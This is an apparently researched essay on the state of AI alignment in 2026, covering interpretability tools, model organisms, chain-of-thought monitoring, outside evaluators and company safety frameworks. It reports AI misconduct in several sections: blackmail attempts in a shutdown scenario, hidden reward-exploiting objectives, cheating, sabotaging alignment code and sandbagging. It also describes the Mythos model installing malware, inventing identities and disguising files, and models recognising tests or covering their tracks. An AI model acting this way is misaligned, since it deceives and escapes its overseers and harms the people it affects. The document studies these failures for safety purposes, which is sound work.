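In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to read concepts that a model was using but not writing down. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, which each layer revises in turn. The last layer's version determines what the model writes next. People can't tell what the numbers in the middle layers mean by looking at them.

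To translate them, the researchers measured how a small change to a middle-layer activation would alter the final activation at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendencies:

J = E[∂f / ∂h]

Here h is the middle-layer activation, f is the final activation at the same or a later position, and E is the average over positions and prompts. To read a particular activation, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step:

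lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The function norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn a final activation into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the resulting list are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

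Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes Claude completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens partway through the layers, although it is in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

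One good example could be luck, so Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger test. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the lens pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item, and the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part the lens picks up, typically 6% or 7% of the total variance, and the remainder. When they scaled both parts to the same strength, swapping the part the lens picks up worked in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder worked in 5%. A tool that only produced plausible words would have failed this test, so researchers can at least test whether such a tool works.

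Two neuroscientists from outside AI research also questioned the work before it came out. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, while the report was still changing, partly in response to their queries. This check was limited because Anthropic invited the commentary and the two are experts on consciousness, not on whether the lens will make AI safer. Critics whom Anthropic did not invite can also test the method, because the company released code and a demonstration on models that anyone can download.

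### Tests on concealed behaviour

A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognised the test. In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, and the model attempted blackmail in none of the 180 runs. But the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the patterns for more than two dozen such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

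It is encouraging that the researchers found a weakness in their own company's model that a perfect score had hidden, and that they published it. The result is still worrying, because the score had overstated how safe the model was, and other good scores may do the same. In most of the altered runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so suspicion only partly explained its good behaviour. Removing so many patterns may also have disturbed something besides suspicion, so the 7% is a poor guide to what the model would do in a real office.

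Researchers also train models to have a known fault and then try to detect it. They call these models "model organisms", after organisms such as fruit flies that biologists study, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained one to believe that the reward models that scored its answers in training had exploitable biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and conceal this. The researchers then asked teams to find the hidden objective, some with access to the model's internals and some without. This design gives the organisers a limited way to recognise whether a search has succeeded, because they know the right answer and the searchers don't.

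Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens to the same model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 entries on all kinds of prompts, including a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective, and an older version of the technique found neither in the model that had it. However, the researchers already knew the objective and counted the words connected with it. Someone who didn't know it would have seen the two words in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "prompt", and would have had to guess that they mattered.

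Another model organism had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become deceptive more generally. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's answers. These words were almost absent in an unmodified version. Safety training weakened the signal but did not remove it. On requests unrelated to code, the lens showed no sign of the problem.

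The researchers do not claim that the lens would reveal all harmful planning, and one of their experiments suggests what it might miss. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the part of the model that the lens reads, and well-practised deception might too. The lens is therefore some way from meeting the 2024 standard of a method that always finds the worst in a model that is trying to hide it.

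### Written reasoning that people can monitor

A simpler way for companies to see what a model is doing is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes to itself while working on a problem. In a single pass through a model, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so reasoning that needs more steps than one pass allows has to go through written text, where people or other models can read it. Dearnaley cites a study in which a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of its cheating, while one that read its reasoning caught 95%, even though the monitor was a weaker model than the one it watched.

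Dearnaley considers this more luck than achievement. Users found in 2020 that models solved problems better when asked to work step by step, and the benefit to safety was a by-product. Researchers have worried since 2022 that this benefit would not last, because models might learn a private shorthand or developers might find it more efficient to let them reason without words. In early 2026, Dearnaley thought neither had happened yet.

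Even readable reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer. Dearnaley notes that models sometimes settle on an option without writing down why, or justify afterwards what they were going to do anyway. One study he cites found that such gaps mostly arise on easier problems, where the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. The person in the 2024 discussion wanted trustworthy reasoning to last until AGI, and another participant thought this quite likely by default. If it doesn't last, tools like the J-lens will matter more, since they don't depend on what a model writes.

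### Google DeepMind's turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

Many early interpretability researchers hoped to understand models so completely that they could certify them as safe. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability alone was unlikely to provide that degree of reliability. His team cut back on reverse-engineering models for its own sake and spent more time applying existing tools, including old and simple ones, to practical safety problems. Nanda urged other teams to do the same. He described the change as giving up a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" for a high chance of a "medium big deal".

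If researchers cared only about appearing to succeed, Nanda's team would have had little reason to retreat publicly from a method it had spent years on. The team could have kept publishing about the method, and nobody outside would have known that its members had lost faith in it. Such a retreat is more likely in a field that can judge its own work. But a disappointment is easier to recognise than a success, and Yudkowsky's charge was mainly about false successes. The team also conceded that one of the more ambitious routes to safety had not worked out, and it moved effort towards tractable problems, a drift that both Yudkowsky and Christiano complained of in 2022.

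Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, used the occasion to complain more broadly that large parts of the field were no longer even trying to do work that could solve misalignment. He said some were gathering evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and others were improving models by trial and error. He wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a solution would work. He later added that he had put it too strongly, and that pragmatic interpretability was not the main thing he had in mind.

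Rohin Shah replied that monitoring written reasoning, helping people to supervise stronger systems, and limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do could each prevent catastrophe, though perhaps no one would know beforehand that they would. He thought the vast majority of the world's progress comes from this kind of engineering. Shah was defending work at his own company, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He said that if the chance of survival is somewhere in the middle of the logistic success curve, many practical improvements should raise it. He found it odd that Ngo dismissed such improvements while putting p(doom) below 50%.

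They disagree partly about what AI developers will be able to learn before the stakes become too high. If superhuman systems fail in much the same ways as current ones, Shah's engineers are already working on the right problem. But if the important failures appear only in systems that people can no longer check, it matters a great deal whether anyone knows in advance that a method will work.

### Handing the research to AI systems

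A common hope is that AI systems will do most of the remaining work. People would make as much progress as they can on the easier problems, then use the best model they trust as an automated researcher on the harder ones. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls this a very good plan, but also gives reasons why people cannot leave the hard problems to AI systems.

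Automation of alignment research will probably come gradually, so the hard problems may arrive while the research still needs a lot of human work. Developers also have to align the automated researcher, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who have never worked on the hard problems will not know what to ask for or how to judge the answers. A company racing its competitors may not have time to let the automated researcher finish.

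The concern about judging answers repeats point 38. If people cannot tell real progress from apparent progress, a thousand tireless researchers will only produce noise faster. Model organisms help when researchers have planted a fault and can check whether it is gone, but nobody can plant a fault that only a superhuman system could have. Dearnaley likens trusting an imperfectly aligned system with alignment research to asking something that may be part fox to design a henhouse. He notes that researchers have already caught deliberately misaligned models sabotaging alignment code.

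### Two assessments of the remaining work

Hubinger and Dearnaley both start from a diagram by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that shows how hard alignment might be. Its scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP, to impossible.

Hubinger thinks current models are "pretty well aligned" and would expect to succeed if developers only had to train away faults that they can easily detect. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed even this, on the grounds that companies and governments would first have to take extinction risk more seriously. But Hubinger's main point is that nobody has yet met the problems that made people expect alignment to be hard. One is supervising a system that does things too complex for people to follow, and people can still follow what today's models do. The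 other is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will go on doing so where nobody can check. In early 2024 he had named three ways in which this second problem could prove serious, and had attached a probability to each:

| How a model might become misaligned | Hubinger's chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, before any further training | 5–10% | Lowered to 1–5% |
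| Training that rewards good results brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen in practice, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, rewards seeking money and power | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, and still the most worrying |

Hubinger gave his figures before he checked them, which makes this a better test of a recognition function than a claim of success would be. The post also began as a document for Anthropic staff, so it is a small example of what Yudkowsky said happens in surviving worlds, where key people look for flaws in their own plans. The results are modest. Hubinger revised only one figure, lowering his estimate for the danger he had already thought least likely by about five percentage points.

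If Hubinger is right, today's models would be well behaved whether alignment is moderately difficult or extremely hard. Their good behaviour would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on which of these is true, the question that matters most. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that today's systems have already shown that a system can be intelligent without optimising ruthlessly. That would be evidence about the hard part of alignment if it remains true of systems trained for much longer on real-world tasks.

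Dearnaley is more optimistic about how much the field has already learned. He uses Yudkowsky's list as a record of what most alignment researchers, including himself, feared in 2022, and goes through it to see which fears remain. His own p(doom) was once at least twice what it is now. To place alignment on Olah's scale, he compared the effort that people have put into it with the effort behind other problems, using language models to make most of the estimates:

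| Problem | Estimated effort in person-years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of steam engines, about 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 | Reasonably safe by 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | About 3.5 million | Six Moon landings in seven attempts |
| P versus NP, since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 | Unsolved |
| AI safety, since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 | Perhaps 10–20% done |

He concludes that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe and easier than reaching the Moon. The range for AI safety is so wide because the language models used different criteria for whom to count, and he says the 10–20% figure is a gut feeling. The comparison also assumes that steady work can solve alignment. If alignment needs a discovery that nobody has made, as P versus NP seems to, person-years are a poor measure of how much work is left.

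Dearnaley's review is most useful for separating the difficulty of the problem from the competence of the field. Several old fears faded because of how language models turned out. In 2022, researchers worried that nobody could write down human values precisely enough for a machine, or that an AI would think in concepts people could not understand. Models trained on human writing pick up both the values and the concepts, although understanding human values is different from caring about them. These are reasons to think the problem is easier than it looked, but they are weak evidence about the field's competence, since companies built language models mainly for other purposes. Dearnaley credits the field with the progress in interpretability, the model organisms, and the methods for getting useful work out of a model that developers do not fully trust.

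How much that competence should count depends on why a person was pessimistic. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that people mistakenly thought he believed alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. A big reason for his pessimism was that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges he considered central, such as how to aim a powerful AI at any goal at all. Someone who shares that view should become noticeably more hopeful if researchers move to those challenges. Better tools for inspecting current models would reassure them only as far as the tools help aim a far more capable one. Yudkowsky thought the real problems were out of reach, so he has less reason to be reassured by either the shift in research or the better tools.

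Dearnaley is fairly hopeful about the difficulty of the work but doubts that it will be finished in time. He would like it done within about five years. If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, the total work done will by then be about two and a half times what it is now. That would bring the work to 25% complete if it is 10% complete today, or to 50% if it is 20% complete today. Growth of 50% a year would multiply the workforce more than sevenfold but the total work done only fourfold, because most of the new people would arrive late. The same starting points would then reach 40% and 80%. The calculation assumes that each additional year of work brings the solution closer by the same amount, so anyone who accepts point 38 will think that even these figures are too high.

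## Outside testing and government safety institutes

A developer that tests its own models chooses both the tests and the results it publishes. Outside evaluation can correct for this because people who do not work for the developer test its models or check its safety work. Such evaluation hardly existed in 2022. The best-known private evaluator, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), began as a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The earliest assessment listed in METR's *Featured Research*, dated March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Claude. The team became a separate organisation in December 2023, and in August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

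Britain and the United States each founded a government AI safety institute in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up bodies like the British one.

### How an evaluation works

Testers need the developer's consent to evaluate an unreleased model, usually under a voluntary agreement. At the British institute, researchers switch off many of the restrictions in the public version and set the model long or difficult tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. They want to know what the model could do if someone misused it or if it had more freedom than its developer intended. They give their findings to the developer, which can strengthen the model's safeguards before release. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the institute does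 not approve or ban models, so the developer decides what to do next.

Evaluators also have to check that a result means what it appears to mean. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to complete a checklist about anything that might make the results misleading. It also had an AI system read GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR judged this unlikely in its *Progress Report* (2025), although the same check caught many cases of cheating. METR left details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning out of the published evaluation. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of these cuts affected the conclusions, but readers could not verify this.

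Anyone can test a model that can be downloaded without asking its developer, and METR has evaluated several from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the company's involvement. But these tests come after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Researchers at the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, found that two recent downloadable models had about the same cyber abilities as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If one company restricts a dangerous ability because of a test, a downloadable model may therefore offer the same ability in less than a year.

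Some outside reviews look at a company's argument instead of its model. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR found that it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a good deal before automating it completely. METR's next investigation at the company was about that possibility.

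### The British and American institutes

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute in October 2023, he said companies should not be "marking their own homework". He also said the government would not "rush to regulate", as The Courier reported in *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority*. The institute still reflects both statements, since it is part of the science department and has no legal power to make a company share a model. In 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting excellent technical staff, although it pays less than private companies.

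The American institute began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, under an executive order from President Biden. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with regulation, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the centre's main role had hardly changed. It would still evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and by the end of November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

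The change of name probably matters less than the budget. The centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The United States therefore spends far less on testing than Britain, even though it has most of the leading developers and Britain has none. METR raised about seven times the American centre's yearly budget in six months, though its donors may pay over several years.

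The British institute's access to new models proved insecure in September 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1. The institute confirmed that no organisation outside the United States had access to it. Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute still had some access, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release, a government spokesperson told LBC (*PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*).

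On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about the institute's access, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). If Politico's report is right, the institute lost access for reasons unrelated to its work, despite having a good record and willing partners.

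### What the institute found in Mythos

In a 2026 test, the British institute gave a version of Anthropic's Mythos a task and considerable freedom in how to carry it out. Without being told to, the model tried to install malicious software. It invented identities to persuade people to approve what it was doing, then rewrote files to make them look harmless. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. According to Eastern Eye, the institute had never seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting.

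A single hour-long exercise shows that a model can behave this way but not how often it would. The finding is still strong evidence that outside testing works as a way to discover model behaviour, because the institute found some that the builders of such systems had not anticipated.

Its effect on what Anthropic released is much harder to establish. The institute passes its findings to the developer in private, and developers have little reason to describe problems they fix before launch. The dozens of vulnerabilities that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention suggest that testing leads to repairs. But a repair costs a company far less than cancelling a product, and even a careless company would want to fix a fault that could embarrass it. Repairs are likely whether or not humanity is on course to survive, so they should change an estimate of survival only a little.

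### METR's report on Anthropic

The most ambitious outside investigation so far examined a company's research instead of one of its models. If AI systems greatly speed up AI development, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to measure how much AI had already sped up the company's work. They saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and internal surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen staff. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

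| Question | METR's answer | How sure METR was |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast | Would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times |
| How fast have benchmark scores risen since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| How much of the speed-up comes from using AI? | Around 80% | Very unsure |
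| Did faster growth in training compute cause it? | No | Confident |
| Will anything hold progress back in the next 12 months? | No significant bottleneck seen | Not confident, having changed its view several times |

The benchmark figure comes from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test results into one score. METR warned that the figure may exaggerate real progress because the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees does not speed up the company by the same amount.

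Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the cuts included the analysis of bottlenecks, on which any forecast of further acceleration depends. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and which conclusions relied on it. It acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

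Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. A full account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might lead its rivals to do the same, which would increase the danger that METR was investigating. But the argument also suits the company, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the cuts it justifies.

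METR's change of view is still informative. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so whatever it saw was strong enough to overcome its doubts. But soon afterwards OpenAI published research on its own progress, with fuller data, and found only a small increase on a similar measure. The two companies may differ, or the measure may be unreliable, and the redacted evidence might have shown which.

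The report is weaker evidence of Anthropic's openness than it may appear. The company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and investors might well be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast, so allowing METR to publish this was not necessarily a sacrifice. METR's accompanying review was less flattering, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If Anthropic had wanted only praise, it would have avoided an evaluator that was free to publish such criticism.

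### Whether the evaluators are independent

During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. METR disclosed the offer and now requires anyone in that position to withdraw from the work. It also said that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time. But METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board.

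Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the legal standard for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the task and has authority over Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. Replying to such criticism in an email to Mother Jones, a METR employee said the organisation considers it extremely important to reduce these pressures, and therefore takes no money from AI companies and tries to be open about the terms of its work. The companies do give METR free access to their models, which it uses for its own research as well as for evaluations.

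The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard for evaluator independence called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

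METR's new rule covers job offers, and any evaluator could adopt it. An evaluator's hope of future access is harder to deal with, because it affects the whole organisation and no individual can remove it by stepping aside. The remedy would be access that the company cannot withdraw, which in practice requires a law or a contract with a third party.

METR's record counts somewhat against the suspicion that it is too friendly. It criticised Anthropic's survey in May 2026 and still obtained its deepest access yet in August, so the criticism did not end the relationship. This could be because Anthropic wants to hear about its mistakes or because the criticism was mild enough to tolerate, and one case is not enough to tell which.

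### Evaluators inside the companies

During METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the industry to slow down. He proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like its employees have, so that the evaluators could report incidents and check whether the developer kept its safety commitments. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

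Anthropic acted within five weeks. On 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they may publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. These terms are much better than those of the November report, which came from a separate project that had begun earlier. The new terms are working if the embedded team's first reports contain most of their evidence.

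METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, as UA.News explains in *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. When Anthropic made its announcement, OpenAI had only promised an equivalent. OpenAI did let one person from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. The test was valuable, but it did not give outside evaluators a permanent presence at OpenAI.

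Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said it was better than nothing but that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He thought they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would find real problems only where they had time to look. He suggested watching whether the number of evaluators rises as the models become more capable.

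More basically, the comparison with banks fails because METR has no authority over Anthropic. A bank supervisor works for an authority that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove the supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. The embedded team may greatly improve what the public knows, but someone else would have to impose any consequences.

### Models that notice a test

Even an independent evaluator with full access has to deal with models that recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's staged blackmail scenario.

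A good result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests, as some made-up figures show. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. A pass is then about 3.2 times as likely from the safe model. If the unsafe model recognises half of its tests and behaves as well as the safe one whenever it does, it passes 62.5% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. If it recognises every test, a pass is no evidence of safety. A developer could therefore see scores rise steadily as its models got better at spotting tests, even if they were no safer.

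This problem weakens good results more than bad ones. A model that deceives people in a test has at least shown that it can, as Mythos did. But bad results can also mislead, because a model that suspects a scenario is fictional might do things that it would refuse to do to real people.

Evaluators can respond by reading a model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5, or by inspecting its internal computations. Both normally require more access than a conversation with the finished product, so evaluators depend more on developers' goodwill as models get better at recognising tests. Evaluators can also watch what models do in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record their agents' actions as critical to security and protect them, because agents are starting to cover up their own misbehaviour.

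### A first step, or a substitute

There is a good case that the testing bodies are the beginning of stronger oversight. A government cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities that nobody knows how to measure, and it needs officials who understand the technology to write sensible rules. The British institute has supplied both methods of measurement and knowledgeable officials. On 30 November 2026 its directors told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham proposed a G20 agreement that would include independent verification of AI development, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

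Testing bodies could grow just as fast even if AI companies never faced binding requirements. They cost little compared with building AI. Companies can point to them as proof of responsibility, and a government can fund one without confronting an industry that it hopes will make the country rich. Three years after Sunak's announcement, the British institute still relies on companies inviting it to test their models.

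If outside testing grows in 90% of the futures in which governments eventually impose binding limits and in 75% of those in which they never do, its growth is only 1.2 times as likely in futures with limits. Someone who had put the chance of binding limits at 50% should therefore raise it to about 55% after seeing testing grow. The effect on p(doom) would be smaller still, since limits might come too late or not work.

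More budgets, institutes and reports would add little to this evidence, because we would expect them in both kinds of future. It would be a much better sign if outside testers objected to a finished and profitable model, the developer disagreed, and the model stayed unreleased until the testers were satisfied. The opposite sign would be a published finding of serious danger, followed by a release on schedule and no penalty for the company. Neither the Mythos test nor METR's report set up such a conflict between testers and developer, since neither body had the power to stop anything. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, but the company itself chose the delay and its length.

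Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will sign their agreement in November 2027. If it gives inspectors the right to enter companies that object, that will be hard to reconcile with the view that nothing binds AI companies. An agreement that relies on continued voluntary cooperation would be expected under both readings.

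## Company safety frameworks and whether their promises were kept

No outside tester can hold back a dangerous model, so the company that built it still decides whether to do so. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance how they will make this decision. It names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the company promises at each. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted something similar by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

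### How a framework works

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), began as a set of if-then commitments. Each starts from a capability threshold, such as a model knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic tests its new models against the threshold, and if a model reaches it, the company must have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, adds classifiers that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, as well as stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how Anthropic judges whether it has met its own conditions, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

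OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the areas the framework covers include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves itself. The top two levels for cybersecurity are High and Critical. A model is High if it can write working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws nobody has reported, or meaningfully help with complex and stealthy intrusions. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the general goal. A Critical model could do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, so OpenAI requires stronger safeguards during development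 as well as before release. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

Testing is the weakest part of these frameworks. In its own review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

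If nobody can tell whether a model has reached a threshold, the company has to use its discretion. Anthropic has applied the safeguards whenever it was unsure, which is cautious, and easy while the safeguards are affordable. When they are very expensive, or the rule requires a pause, a company has an incentive to resolve the uncertainty by concluding that the model is below the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this incentive in its own policy and gave it as one reason for changing the rules.

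### Whether a framework is a plan

A safety framework has some of what Yudkowsky said in point 42 was missing. It is written, public, and specific enough for critics to catch the company breaking it. It also resembles the hope Christiano described of holding back powerful systems until their known flaws were fixed.

However, safety frameworks cover when to stop much more thoroughly than how to make an AI safe. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above, the levels for the most dangerous systems, largely undefined until it knew more. It expected that some safeguards at those levels would be beyond any single company, and it hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would coordinate. Relying on governments for the hardest part was a clear weakness in the plan. By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that government action was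 moving slowly and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

Seven outside experts reached a similar conclusion when they graded nine developers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They found that even the three best, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had "no explicit safety strategy" for systems that might match or exceed human abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in November 2026 in a section of *AI #195* titled "There Is No Plan", where he invited any AI company with a better plan to tell him.

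The frameworks are therefore some evidence against point 42, since an incomplete plan is better than none. They would be much stronger evidence if companies followed them even when doing so was expensive, and enough promises are now on record to check whether they have.

### The main promises

| Promise | When it fell due | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of the computing power it had secured so far would go to alignment | Over four years, to July 2027 | The alignment team never came near 20%, according to *Fortune*'s sources, and OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024 | Sam Altman said OpenAI had "a lot more to do" but gave no figures |
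| Google, OpenAI and others, July 2023: public reports on significant new models | At each release | In 2025 Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 | Google called its release experimental; OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Sixteen companies at the Seoul summit, May 2024: a published safety framework | February 2025 | Most of the largest developers published one, xAI at first only a draft; Mistral and Z.ai still had none in mid-2026 | Mistral's leaders play down the risks; Z.ai defers to government guidance |
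| Anthropic, September 2023: ASL-3 safeguards for any model that needs them | When a model reached the threshold | Anthropic activated them in May 2025 | It could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold |
| Anthropic, September 2023: a pause if the required safeguards were not ready | When a model outran its safeguards | Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026 | Competition, unclear thresholds and a lack of regulation |
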